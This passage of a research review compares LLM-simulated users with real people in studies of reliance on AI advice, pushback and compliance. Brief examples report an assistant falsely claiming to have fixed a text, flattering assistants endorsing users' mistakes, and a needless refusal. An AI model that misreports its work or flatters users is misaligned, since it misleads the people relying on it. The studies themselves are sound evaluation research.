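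The models made the opposite mistake with the subject of the question, giving it too much weight when it had little influence on people. When the assistant sounded certain, Qwen 72B relied on it for 55% of mathematics questions and 2% of law questions, while people did so for 90% and 83%. Mistral Small's differences between subjects were off from the human ones by 8.3 points on average, compared with about 3.5 points between two simulated human groups. The rule that ignores the subject had an error of 4.6 points, and no model did better. Qwen 0.5B tied with it because it never relied on the assistant and so showed no differences between subjects.

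Wang and Hu then tested whether the models were responding to the questions or to the assistant's stated specialty. They paired every question with all five specialties, so that a mathematics assistant might answer a question about religion, and ran the pairs on three models. With strong phrases, Qwen 72B relied on 43% of the religion assistant's answers to religion questions, but only 2.5% of the mathematics assistant's answers to the same questions. Averaged over the five subjects, a matching specialty raised reliance by 24 percentage points in Qwen 72B, 13 points in Mistral Small and 7 points in Qwen 7B.

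A one-word description of the assistant therefore strongly affected whether these models trusted it. We don't know whether people would react as strongly, because the assistants in the original game always answered questions in their own subject. The models' trust also depended on the question, perhaps because they were surer of some answers than others, but Wang and Hu didn't measure how many of the questions each model could answer by itself.

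### A better level and a worse effect

The first group of models also played the game with the eight user descriptions in the prompt, which varied in familiarity with trivia, use of chat assistants, and habit of checking answers. The descriptions reduced Phi 3.5's average error on the human rates from 37.8 to 20.0 points, the lowest in the study. Its reliance on weak answers dropped from 77% to 35%, while its reliance on strong ones fell only from 93% to 82%. The resulting gap of 47 points was closer than any other model's to the human difference of 77 points.

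But the same descriptions made Phi worse at reproducing the differences between subjects, and its error on this measure rose from 10.3 to 17.2 points. With weak phrases, for example, it now relied on 54% of answers about religion and 19% of answers about philosophy, while people relied on 7% and 6%. An evaluator who checked only the average error would have seen only an improvement.

The descriptions helped much less with the models that were too skeptical. Qwen 0.5B still never relied on the assistant, and Qwen 7B's reliance on strong answers fell from 10% to 7%, further from the human rate.

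### How far the comparison can be trusted

The human data consist of 15 average rates from 50 people. Without the individual decisions, Wang and Hu couldn't tell how much players differed or calculate exact margins of error. Their estimate for a repeat of the human study treats every decision as independent, although one person's decisions are probably related. The random assignment of phrases to questions also adds some uncertainty.

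In the A/B version, swapping the letters also changed the models' reliance rates by 4 to 8 points on average, depending on the model, and by as much as 25 points for one combination of subject and confidence. Averaging the two orders removes this bias, but a model that is sensitive to the letters may also be sensitive to other arbitrary choices in the prompt.

None of this could easily produce a 44-point gap on confident answers. A difference in incentives might explain more of it. The human players could score only by relying on the assistant, but Wang and Hu's description of the models' prompt doesn't mention points. If the prompt left out the scoring rule, the models had no reason to risk relying on the assistant instead of looking everything up.

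The age of the models is a more serious limitation. All seven date from 2024, the largest has 72 billion parameters and ran in compressed form, and none was a frontier model. The study is good evidence against using these models as stand-ins for people in this task, but it doesn't show whether the models evaluators would choose today behave the same way.

### Credibility labels on news headlines

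Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, included a much newer model, GPT-5.2. Their human participants rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. A control group of 278 people saw only the headlines, and another 244 people saw each headline with an AI's credibility label, ranging from "Inaccurate" to "Accurate".

The researchers then turned each human rating into a prompt. It contained the participant's political affiliation and, where available, details such as age, gender and education, followed by the headline and any label the participant had seen. GPT-5.2, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.2 3B each gave one rating per prompt. The researchers ran the same statistical tests on the human and simulated ratings.

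They measured the effect of the labels with partial eta squared:

partial eta squared = variation linked to the factor ÷ (variation linked to the factor + unexplained variation)

This measure gives the share of variation in ratings associated with one factor, after excluding the variation that the other factors in the analysis explain. A value of .003 means that seeing labels accounted for about 0.3% of the remaining variation.

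| | Effect of seeing labels | Difference in that effect between political groups | Preference for headlines from one's own side (points out of 10) | Correlation with human shifts, by headline, label and political group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | .003 | .002 | 0.50 | |
| GPT-5.2 | .002 | negligible | 0.43 | .86 |
| Gemma 2 9B | .001 | .008 | 0.18 | .85 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | .168 | .011 | about 0 | .72 |

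GPT-5.2 was close to people on most of these measures but missed the small difference between political groups in how they responded to the labels. Gemma responded less to the labels overall but exaggerated that political difference. All three models got the direction of the labels' effect right, but the effect on Llama was 56 times the human one. A designer who tested the labels on Llama would conclude that they have a powerful effect, when in people it was barely noticeable.

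Partial eta squared depends on how much ratings vary for other reasons as well as on how far the labels move them, so the .168 doesn't necessarily mean that the labels moved Llama's ratings 56 times as far. Suppose the labels raise the average rating by 0.3 points in two groups of equal size. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2.7 points, partial eta squared is about .003. If the standard deviation is only 0.33, the same shift gives about .17. Simulated ratings may well vary less than human ones, since Hoq and Weninger removed randomness from the models' output and described each participant by only a few traits. Their paper also describes Llama's shifts on individual headlines as inflated in one place and attenuated in another. Comparing average shifts in rating points would be a better test of effect fidelity.

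The tiny human effect is also ambiguous. "Inaccurate" labels presumably lower ratings and "Accurate" labels raise them, so the two partly cancel when everyone who saw labels is compared with everyone who didn't. The .003 effect may therefore considerably understate how much people followed the labels. The last column avoids this problem because its figures treat each headline, label and political group separately, and GPT-5.2's correlation of .86 is the most encouraging result in the study. But correlation measures whether larger human shifts go with larger simulated ones, and it would be just as high if every simulated shift were half the human size.

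The experiment also doesn't distinguish correct labels from wrong ones, so GPT-5.2's results don't provide an overreliance rate. They are still a good sign for simulating how people respond to an AI's assessment.

### Advice from an AI that is often wrong

In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) studied a setting closer to ordinary AI advice. They tested 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to see whether simulated participants could help researchers compare ways of explaining an AI's decisions. In an earlier paper, *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) reported that language models could replicate most conclusions of one user study of explanations.

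To test reliance, Kenny and colleagues adapted an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which people judged from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each model judged 416 cases under three conditions. In the first, it received no advice. In the second, it received an AI's prediction and scores showing how much each piece of information had contributed to it. In the third, the two most similar cases from the AI's training data, with their correct answers, replaced the scores. The researchers aimed for AI predictions that were right 62.5% of the time, as in the human study.

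People in the original experiment were most accurate with the similar cases, less accurate without advice, and least accurate with the contribution scores. Four of the 14 models reproduced this order exactly: GPT-5 mini, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 3.2. Nine others, including GPT-5.5, swapped two adjacent conditions, and one had a tie.

This is weak evidence that the models rely on advice as people do. Three conditions have only six possible orders, and three of those have at most one neighboring pair reversed, so a random order would do at least this well half the time. Some of the differences between the human averages weren't statistically significant, so the correct order is uncertain. The two similar cases also give useful information to anyone who reads them carefully, so a model could do best in that condition without having a human tendency to trust the AI.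 Differences in overreliance and underreliance can also cancel out in accuracy, as they can in the agreement rate.

In a second task, participants worked out people's professions from short biographies. The models were already so accurate on their own that advice could hardly help them, so Kenny and colleagues used the income task for their main analysis of reliance. A model that can do a task alone doesn't have the same reason to follow advice as someone who needs help.

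The paper does offer a useful explanation of why a simulator might rank conditions correctly when its rates are wrong. Suppose a simulator's rate in each condition equals the human rate plus some error. If the error is the same in two conditions, it cancels when we compare them. More generally, the simulator is certain to get the order right whenever

|error in condition A − error in condition B| < |human rate in A − human rate in B|

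In Wang and Hu's results, Mistral Small ranked one pair of conditions correctly and another incorrectly. Its reliance rate was 44 points below the human rate for strong phrases and 2 points above it for weak ones. These errors narrowed the gap between strong and weak phrases by about 45 points, but the human gap was 77 points, so the model still relied more on strong phrases. With moderate phrases, people relied on the algebra assistant 7 points more often than on the philosophy assistant. Mistral Small's rates were 32 points too low for algebra and 8 points too low for philosophy. This 24-point difference in error exceeded the human gap, so the model relied more on the philosophy assistant. A simulator with errors of this size can be trusted to rank only design changes with very large effects on people.

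### Betting on a person or an algorithm

People's reliance also depends on who they think is giving the advice. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) adapted two well-known experiments on algorithm aversion to eight language models. The models weren't playing users, so the results show their default tendencies. These defaults matter for simulation because prompts often don't specify how much the user trusts the assistant, as in τ-bench and ChatBench.

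In the first experiment, the eight models rated from 1 to 100 how much they would trust an algorithm and a human expert with each of 27 tasks, from driving a truck to recommending a film. All eight rated the human expert higher on average, by 5 to 31 points. Similarly, people in the original study trusted the human expert more in 77% of tasks. The models also tended to favor the human expert most strongly in the same tasks as people did.

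In the second experiment, each model saw ten predictions by a human expert, ten by an algorithm and the actual outcomes, then had to bet $100 on which of the two would get the next case right. One had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. In the human experiment this test was based on, people avoided betting on an algorithm once they had seen it make mistakes. The language models tended to do the reverse. Bo and colleagues estimated statistically that the smaller models still bet on the algorithm about 68% of the time when the human expert was the better predictor.

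Asking these models how much they trust an algorithm would therefore have produced realistic answers but a misleading prediction of their behavior.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found a pro-technology leaning in models that had much more information about the people they were imitating. Each "digital twin" received one real person's answers to over 500 questions and then answered new questions as that person. The twins were more accepting of algorithmic hiring than the people they imitated, and they rated creative ideas lower because a human had come up with them. Beck and colleagues found that people who view AI more favorably tend to accept more of its errors. We don't know whether this also holds for digital twins, because these studies recorded the twins' opinions but not their responses to wrong advice.

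Bo and colleagues repeated both experiments in January 2026 with six newer models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4 families. The average difference in stated trust almost disappeared, and the models now rated the algorithm above the human more often than the reverse. Their bets were also much more accurate. When the human expert was the better predictor, the smaller models' estimated chance of betting on the human rose from about 31% to about 93%.

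That helps a model that has to make decisions, but it doesn't make the model a better simulated user. People often fail to act on a track record. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, for example, 21% of participants deferred to an assistant they knew had always been wrong. A simulator that always follows the evidence would never do this, so its overreliance rate would be lower than people's.

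## Are simulated users too compliant?

Most of the models in the matched experiments were more skeptical of AI answers than people were, but in studies of longer conversations, simulated users seem more compliant than people. When researchers give real and simulated users the same assistant, usually in customer service or sales, the simulated users tend to be more polite and easier to satisfy. If they are also more likely to believe what the assistant tells them, tests that use them will overstate how much people overrely on AI.

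### Real and simulated customers on the same tasks

Zhou and colleagues compared the widest range of simulators with people. In their τ-bench study, 451 people and 31 language models played the same customers in 165 retail and airline tasks, always with GPT-5.2 as the assistant.

The assistant completed 63.6% of the tasks with real customers. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, and reached 77.8% with the most favorable one. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode". Simulated customers tended to supply order numbers and other details at the start, while real ones gave them when the assistant asked. About 49% of GPT-4o's messages contained a word such as "please" or "sorry", compared with 15% of people's. Only 1% were three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's.

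Real customers and simulators also seemed to respond differently to the assistant's mistakes. Real customers complained more than any simulator did, for example about being asked the same thing twice. Simulators more often changed course without objecting, perhaps by offering an email address when another way of identifying themselves had failed. Zhou and colleagues found such changes of course in 19.1% of GPT-4o's messages and 16.5% of those from CoSER-8B, a model trained for role-play, compared with 8.4% of real customers' messages.

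These percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers searched all of the customer's messages for certain words and didn't check whether the assistant had just made an error. The word "instead" counted as a change of course, so the search would presumably include a real customer in the study who asked to exchange a luggage set for the same one "just in red instead", even though the customer was only explaining the request. The pattern also varies between models and tasks. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini changed course less often than people, in 8% of messages compared with 12%.

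Zhou and colleagues' User-Sim Index averages six scores to rate, from 0 to 100, how closely a simulator resembles people. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Three separate groups of people who did the tasks scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

| Score | What it compares | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness and punctuation of messages | 87.4 | 45.1 |
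| Information pattern | How much the customer reveals, and how early | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | Questions, hedging and pushback | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Error reaction | Emotion, accusations and changes of course | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Outcomes | The assistant's success on easier and harder tasks | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings | Survey answers after the conversation | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| Index | Average of the six | 92.7 | 76.0 |

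The best simulator falls short of people mainly in how it writes and how it rates the assistant. The differences between the two columns add up to about 100 points across the six scores. Communication style accounts for 42 points and ratings for 23, but error reaction accounts for only 6.

A low score also doesn't reveal which way a simulator errs. For each feature of the messages, the index compares the simulator's rate with the human rate:

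score = 100 × 2 × (smaller rate) ÷ (simulator's rate + human rate)

The index is 100 when a simulator disputes the assistant's statements as often as people do. A simulator that disputes them half as often scores 67, and so does one that disputes them twice as often. A low score can therefore show that a simulator is unrealistic, but not that it is too compliant.

The four models in the study built specifically to imitate people scored between 46.9 and 67.2, below the best general models. All four are small, but size doesn't fully explain their low scores. HumanLike-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to sound more human, scored 59.8, while Qwen2.5-7B itself scored 69.5. The assistant succeeded less often with all four than with real customers. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complex role-play instructions, rather than to a more realistic level of cooperation.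 UserLM-8B, for example, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

Simulated users seem easier to please outside customer service too. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 real conversations with chatbots in 16 domains, including health, travel and songwriting. They summarized what each user was trying to do and had seven kinds of simulated user attempt the same tasks. The simulated users gave much more positive feedback and expressed joy more often. When given only a generic description of itself as a human user, GPT-4o-mini wrote an average of 418 words per conversation, compared with 150 for real users.

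The simulated users may have been more satisfied partly because they had a better assistant. They all talked to GPT-4o-mini, while the real conversations came from older collections covering other chatbots. Zhou and colleagues' study doesn't have this problem because everyone in it used the same assistant.

### Success rates that err in both directions

Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated customers do not consistently make the assistant's success rate too high, as we would expect if they only made its job easier. They ran each of τ-bench's retail tasks five times, with GPT-4o as both assistant and customer, and chose 18 that ranged from no successes to five. They then had people do those tasks with the same assistant.

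Simulated customers overstated the assistant's success rate on moderately difficult tasks. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with American participants. But on the hardest tasks, where it never succeeded with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. The gap averaged 15.1 points across all six difficulty levels.

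The result on the hardest tasks may be partly due to how the researchers sorted them. Suppose the assistant has a 30% chance of completing a task, whether the customer is real or simulated. It would still fail five times in a row about one time in six (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). The task would then be placed in the hardest group, and the assistant would appear to do better on it with people. This effect is much weaker for moderate tasks, so it probably doesn't explain the 21-point gap there.

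The errors in the two directions also largely cancel. Averaged over the six levels, the assistant succeeded 50.0% of the time with simulated customers and 45.2% of the time with Americans. The simulators didn't inflate the average for speakers of Standard American English, with whom the assistant succeeded 50.6% of the time. The overall inflation came from speakers of African American Vernacular English, with whom it succeeded 39.4% of the time.

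As expected, the simulated customers were more polite than people, using polite expressions in 39.2% of messages compared with 19.9%. But they also asked questions nearly twice as often (in 18.8% of messages compared with 9.8%), and some questions are a way of checking what the assistant has said.

Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real ones to see who was responsible. The assistant alone caused 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with real ones. Real customers caused most of their failures themselves, through misunderstandings or by following only part of their instructions.

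The 48.9% could mean that simulated customers let more of the assistant's errors through, or that they made fewer mistakes of their own, which would also raise the assistant's share of the blame. The figures also cover only failed conversations, so they leave out errors that a customer noticed and got the assistant to correct. An overreliance rate would have to count those errors too.

### Customers who don't want to buy

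Participants in τ-bench can't decide against exchanging a lamp, for example, because the researchers have told them what to want. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) studied people who had a real choice, using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. The customers were parents looking for a partner for an adult son or daughter, and 793 of them paid.

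Chen compared real and simulated customers one message at a time. Chen cut off a real conversation 30%, 60% or 90% of the way through and gave the simulator everything up to that point, along with facts from the customer's profile, such as income and the child's age. The simulator then wrote the customer's next message. A second language model classified both this message and the real customer's actual reply, using five stages from "resisting" to "deciding". Both messages followed the same history, so an earlier divergence in the conversation couldn't explain a difference between them.

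The main test covered 374 conversations, with Claude as the simulator.

| Stage of the next message | Non-buyers, real | Non-buyers, simulated | Buyers, real | Buyers, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Considering a purchase | 21.9% | 40.1% | 33.7% | 46.6% |

Simulated non-buyers showed about half as much resistance as real ones and nearly twice as much interest. One real parent wrote only "Busy", while the simulated parent asked how much the service cost. But the simulator didn't turn non-buyers into buyers, since 4.3% of their messages were at the "deciding" stage in both the real and simulated conversations.

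Sales pressure widened the gap between simulated and real customers. After the agent pitched the service, 45% of real customers' messages and 75% of simulated customers' messages showed that they were considering a purchase. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5% and 4.7%. A company that used these simulated customers to choose a sales technique would overestimate how well a pitch works.

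Chen also scored the stages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding) and subtracted the real customer's score from the simulated one. The average error was +0.40 for non-buyers and +0.09 for buyers. The average for buyers is small because positive and negative errors cancel, though Chen concludes that the simulator reproduces buyers almost exactly. Simulated buyers showed too much interest early and midway through their conversations (+0.20 and +0.28) and too little near the end (−0.20), when real buyers were deciding. For non-buyers the error kept growing, from +0.25 to +0.50.

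Chen tried to make the simulator less compliant with a prompt explaining that real parents can be cold or impatient and might not answer, and that it shouldn't feign interest out of politeness. The average error across both groups fell from +0.24 to −0.04, but the simulator became more resistant in both. Its error fell to +0.10 for non-buyers and −0.19 for buyers, so the gap between the groups barely changed, from 0.30 to 0.29. Chen concludes that the simulator had learned to act uninterested without learning when to do so, and that prompting can't solve the problem.

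That conclusion may be too harsh, because some gap between the groups is unavoidable. Suppose 100 customers have had identical conversations so far, and half will eventually buy. In the next message, 20 of the 50 non-buyers and 5 of the 50 buyers resist. The customers know how interested they are, but a simulator given only the conversation can't tell buyers from non-buyers, so the best it can do is resist 25% of the time. It will look too compliant for the non-buyers, who resist 40% of the time, and too resistant for the buyers, who resist 10% of the time. Chen's simulator showed the same pattern once it was allowed to lose interest.

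The +0.24 average error before the prompt change is the better evidence of excess compliance, since missing information alone wouldn't make a simulator too interested on average. The result held with a DeepSeek model as the simulator, and the gap between the groups was similar when a DeepSeek model classified the messages. But all the data come from one service in one country, and no human checked the classifications. The method also compares only messages that real customers sent, so it doesn't measure how often a simulator keeps talking when a person would have stopped replying.

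### A cooperative manner and acceptance of wrong advice

These studies provide good evidence that simulated users are often too cooperative by default. This doesn't settle whether they also accept wrong advice too often, because a user can thank an assistant warmly and then look the answer up, or complain about the assistant and still follow its advice.

People's feelings about an assistant and their acceptance of its suggestions can change by very different amounts. In *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026), 897 people shopped for clothes with an AI recommender. About a fifth of the conversations used a deliberately bad recommender, which misread requests and searched the catalog poorly. With the bad recommender, average reported frustration rose from 0.06 to 0.16 and satisfaction fell from 0.38 to 0.23. Acceptance of recommendations fell by 10.8%, which wasn't statistically significant.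 A simulator could match these shoppers' frustration closely and still be wrong about how many poor recommendations they accept.

Meshi and colleagues' measure records what people did with the advice, so it is closer to reliance than a count of polite words. They also found that simulators based on human conversations adjusted to the bad recommender more realistically than one that had only a prompt. But shoppers can judge a poor recommendation by looking at the jacket, whereas someone who asks for a medical fact may have no way to tell that the answer is false.

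Willingness to buy has a similar limitation, since it doesn't show whether someone believes the sales agent. The parent who wrote "Busy" may have believed everything the agent said, and a simulated parent who asks about the price hasn't yet accepted any claim. Chen's results suggest that simulators yield too easily to persuasion, which the assistants in Jones and colleagues' experiments also used. But people in those experiments yielded very often, so a simulator that is too easy to sell to might still be no easier than they were to talk out of a correct answer.

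The inflated success rates are even less informative about overreliance. When a τ-bench customer approves the wrong lamp, the assistant fails the task. If simulated customers accepted more of the assistant's errors than people do, its success rate should go down, other things being equal. The increase from 63.6% to as much as 77.8% must therefore come from something else, such as the complete information simulated customers provide. Excess acceptance would fit better with the results on the hardest tasks in Seshadri and colleagues' study, where the assistant did worse with simulated customers, but the way the tasks were sorted could also explain those results.

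In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the assistant left out or misstated information the customer needed in 31.4% of tasks with simulated customers, compared with 12% to 24% for different groups of people. This result bears more closely on missed errors, because simulated customers may have been less likely to notice that something was missing and ask for it. But they may also have asked in ways that made the assistant leave more out, and the figure doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

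Zhou and colleagues' survey comes closer to a direct test, at least for people. Real customers judged that 70.6% of the conversations τ-bench scored as failures had succeeded. Many of them apparently didn't notice that the assistant had done the wrong thing. But the customers were sometimes right, because the benchmark accepts only one end state and some of its tasks are faulty, so 70.6% isn't an overreliance rate. If someone checked which failures were genuine, asking simulators the same question would allow a fair comparison with people.

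The available ratings don't suggest that simulators would be more credulous than people about whether a task is complete. When GPT-5.1 and people rated the same conversations, GPT-5.1 was slightly less inclined to consider the task complete, though it was much more positive about how human the assistant seemed and whether it would use it again. These are averages over all conversations, including those in which the assistant succeeded, so they don't show how often GPT-5.1 would have missed a failure.

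In individual conversations, simulated users are sometimes more compliant than real people and sometimes less. In one of Zhou and colleagues' airline tasks, the assistant retrieved the wrong reservation and a real customer repeatedly replied that it was wrong. When GPT-4o played the customer, the assistant pointed out that a booking was for a trip between Seattle and Dallas, not New York and Chicago. GPT-4o apologized and asked the assistant to add three bags to that booking. GPT-4o was compliant here, but the assistant hadn't told it anything false about the booking. In an example from *MIMESIS* (2026), an assistant falsely claimed to have added missing commas to a text. The real user accepted the claim, while frontier models playing the user pointed out the errors.

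The researchers chose both examples to illustrate a point, so neither shows how often such behavior occurs. In larger samples, Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, found that most of the simulators tested pushed back more often than real users. The main simulator did so especially when the assistant's position seemed to be wrong. These results don't support a general rule that simulators object too little.

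## Do simulated users catch errors that real users let pass?

In November 2026, Huang published evidence that most simulators object more often than real users do. The evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who shared their chats in exchange for free access to GPT models. Unlike τ-bench's customers, these people brought their own questions and opinions, so they had a position to defend when the assistant disagreed.

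### Reactions to agreement and disagreement

Huang searched WildChat for replies in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated as their own. Claude Sonnet 5.5 sorted the candidates without seeing what the user wrote next. A simulator then received the conversation up to and including the assistant's reply and wrote the user's next message, or a marker meaning the user wouldn't answer. GPT-6.1 Sol judged whether each message was pushback, without being told whether a person or a simulator had written it.

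The main comparison covers 855 challenges and 922 endorsements that drew a reply from both the real user and the main simulator, GPT-6 Luna. Huang measured how strongly each responded to the assistant's stance:

stance effect = pushback rate after challenges − pushback rate after endorsements

stance gap = simulator's stance effect − real users' stance effect

The stance gap measures effect fidelity. A negative gap means that the simulator's pushback depends less on whether the assistant agrees with the user than people's pushback does.

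Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements, a stance effect of 12 points. Luna pushed back after 27.1% of each, so its stance effect was zero, which is 12 points lower than that of real users (95% confidence interval for the difference −17 to −8).

The size of the gap depends on what counts as pushback. Luna said that the assistant had misread the request in 21.2% of its replies to challenges, often with a phrase such as "I meant", compared with 5.7% for real users. Huang counted such replies separately, but when Claude read 40 of Luna's, 19 insisted on the original request in other words. Another 19 reinterpreted it, often by inventing something the user had never mentioned. If 30% to 50% of these replies are pushback, the gap shrinks to between −8 and −5 points, and if all of them are, it disappears. Counting them all would also make Luna look even more argumentative,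 objecting to 48% of challenges compared with 26% for real users.

### Objections that follow the facts

Huang also had a language model judge whether the assistant was correct when it challenged the user, and whether the user's claim was correct when the assistant endorsed it. The table shows how often each kind of reply led to pushback.

| Assistant's reply | Real users | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
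| Challenge, judged correct | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenge, judged incorrect | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsement, judged correct | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsement, judged incorrect | 12.2% | 58.1% |

Real users objected about 5 points more often when the assistant was wrong than when it was right. For Luna, the difference was 28 points when the assistant challenged the user and 42 points when it agreed with the user. Luna objected no more often than real users did when the assistant correctly challenged the user, so most of its extra objections came when the assistant was wrong.

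This also explains why Luna's overall stance effect was zero. Luna pushed back slightly more after challenges than after endorsements when the assistant was right, and did the reverse when the assistant was wrong, so the two differences nearly cancelled.

A user who gives in to a wrong challenge abandons a sound position, which is overreliance on any definition. A user who accepts a wrong endorsement was already mistaken. The advice changed nothing, so the appropriateness view does not count this as overreliance. Luna objected more often than people did in both cases. The difference was larger for wrong endorsements, but Luna still objected to wrong challenges about twice as often as people did.

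In one conversation, the user argued that black holes never swallow anything from a distant observer's point of view, since an object would need infinite time to reach the horizon and the black hole would evaporate first. The assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees the object cross. The real user then restated the argument. Luna, which was playing the same user and was supposed to hold the same view, objected that the argument failed because the infinite time was an artifact of the coordinate system.

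Claude read 20 conversations in which Luna disputed an endorsement. In 10 of them, Luna had corrected the user's own claim, which none of the real users had done. This would be a serious problem for a developer testing whether a flattering assistant reinforces people's mistakes, because Luna would object to more than half of the false endorsements, while only about one real user in eight did.

### Simulated students who know the answer

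Huang suggests that Luna behaves like an expert checking facts rather than like a user with a position to defend, but didn't measure what Luna or the real users knew. Studies of simulated students offer more direct evidence, because the correct answers are known and real students often get them wrong.

Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared six language models with 2,359 Norwegian primary-school pupils on a reading test. The prompt described a typical fifth-grader who might not always answer correctly. The pupils got 69% of the answers right, while the models got 96% to 98%. Random guessing produced a spread of scores closer to the pupils' than any of the models did.

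Simulators also rarely make the mistakes that people make. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models real conversations between math tutors and middle-school students and had them write the student's next message. When the real student had made an error, prompted models made the same one only 1% to 3% of the time. Matching a specific error is hard because a student can go wrong in many ways, but Chang and colleagues also found in ChatBench that simulators without training on human data didn't make human mistakes.

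Even when a prompt supplies the mistake, simulators tend to abandon it. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) told models to play a student who had given a particular wrong answer, then gave them feedback from a teacher. On arithmetic problems, Llama 3.3 70B switched to the correct answer 91% of the time when the feedback addressed the misconception behind the error, 89% when it addressed a different misconception, and 73% when it said only that the answer was wrong. The small difference between the first two rates suggests that the model was solving the problem again from its own knowledge.

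The experiment shows how a simulator can be too compliant and too accurate at once. The simulated students accepted almost any correction, even an irrelevant one, and still ended up with the right answer. However, the experiment had no human comparison, and the prompt gave the models the wrong answer without the misconception behind it, so they had little basis for keeping that answer.

### Differences between simulators

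Huang tested four other simulators, including three Claude models that were each tested on only about 200 conversations. In all these samples, real users pushed back after about 20% of challenges and 8% to 9% of endorsements.

| Simulator | Pushback after challenges | Pushback after endorsements | Stance gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | −12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | −4 |
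| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | +5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | +8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | −5 |

Sonnet and Opus responded to the assistant's stance about as much as people did, but pushed back more than twice as often. An evaluator would therefore prefer them to Luna based on the stance gap alone, but not based on the overall pushback rate alone. Haiku's pushback rate was the closest to people's and the only one below it. Its sample was too small to show whether its stance effect differed from people's.

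Excess skepticism is therefore common among these models but not universal. Sol, like Luna, responded strongly to errors. It pushed back after 62% of incorrect challenges, compared with 26% of correct ones, and after 51% of incorrect endorsements, compared with 18% of correct ones. Sonnet and Opus also objected more when the assistant was wrong.

### Examples and a limit on knowledge

Huang tried two ways of making Luna more realistic. One was to add three real users' replies to the prompt for each test conversation, taken from similar conversations where the assistant had taken the same stance. As a control, Huang used three random replies from real users instead.

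Both sets of examples brought Luna's pushback rate down to about 24%, closer to the human rate. But Luna still pushed back almost equally often after challenges and endorsements, and the well-matched examples worked no better than the random ones. Luna seems to have learned from the examples how people write, but not when they object.

The other approach was to tell Luna to use only the knowledge the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed. Huang tested this on 360 conversations, with a preset target of halving the effect of the assistant's correctness on Luna's pushback. The effect fell from 41 to 31 points, well short of the target.

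The new prompt gave Luna a realistic stance effect of 12 points, compared with 10 for real users in the same conversations. Nearly all of the improvement came from wrong endorsements, where pushback fell from 57% to 41%. After wrong challenges, it only fell from 54% to 52%. Luna became less likely to refute its own claims but still resisted wrong advice about as often as before, and resistance to wrong advice matters most for measuring overreliance.

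This result also complicates the idea that Luna objects only because it knows too much, since limiting its knowledge should then have reduced objections to both kinds of error. But the prompt may not have limited Luna's knowledge at all, and Luna may simply have followed the direct instruction to pay attention to agreement. Luna also declined to reply in 13% of cases, up from 3.5%.

### How far to trust the WildChat comparison

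The comparison by correctness is the most relevant to overreliance but also the least reliable. Huang hadn't planned it, and the model that judged correctness, GPT-6.1 Sol, belongs to the same family as Luna. The two probably judge many claims alike, so Luna would tend to dispute the claims that Sol marked as wrong, even where both were mistaken. The "incorrect" label also covers challenges that were merely unwarranted, such as a needless refusal, and a user can object to one of those without having caught a factual error.

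Huang checked this by having Claude Opus 5.5 judge correctness in 150 of the challenges. The two judges agreed only moderately, and real users look more sensitive to errors with Opus's labels, pushing back after 14% of correct challenges and 27% of incorrect ones. Luna pushed back after 25% and 50%. Because Luna objected nearly twice as often as people whether the assistant was right or wrong, it seems more argumentative in general rather than unusually good at spotting errors. But the groups were small, and Huang didn't repeat the check for endorsements, where the difference between Luna and real users was much larger.

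Huang's pushback judge may also have missed some real objections. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) treats a reworded request as a sign of dissatisfaction, because users often rephrase a question without saying that the first answer was bad. Of the messages that the judge classified as pushback, 88% had human labels of negative feedback from that study. But the judge missed 4 of 20 short messages in which real users sent a challenged request again, and it found only about 45% of the disagreements in a separate public dataset.

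Missed objections could explain some of the gap between Luna and real users, but probably not all of it. Suppose the judge missed half of the real users' objections and none of Luna's. Real users' objection rates would then double to 48% for wrong challenges and 24% for wrong endorsements. Luna would no longer object more often than real users to wrong challenges, but its 58% rate for wrong endorsements would still be more than double theirs.

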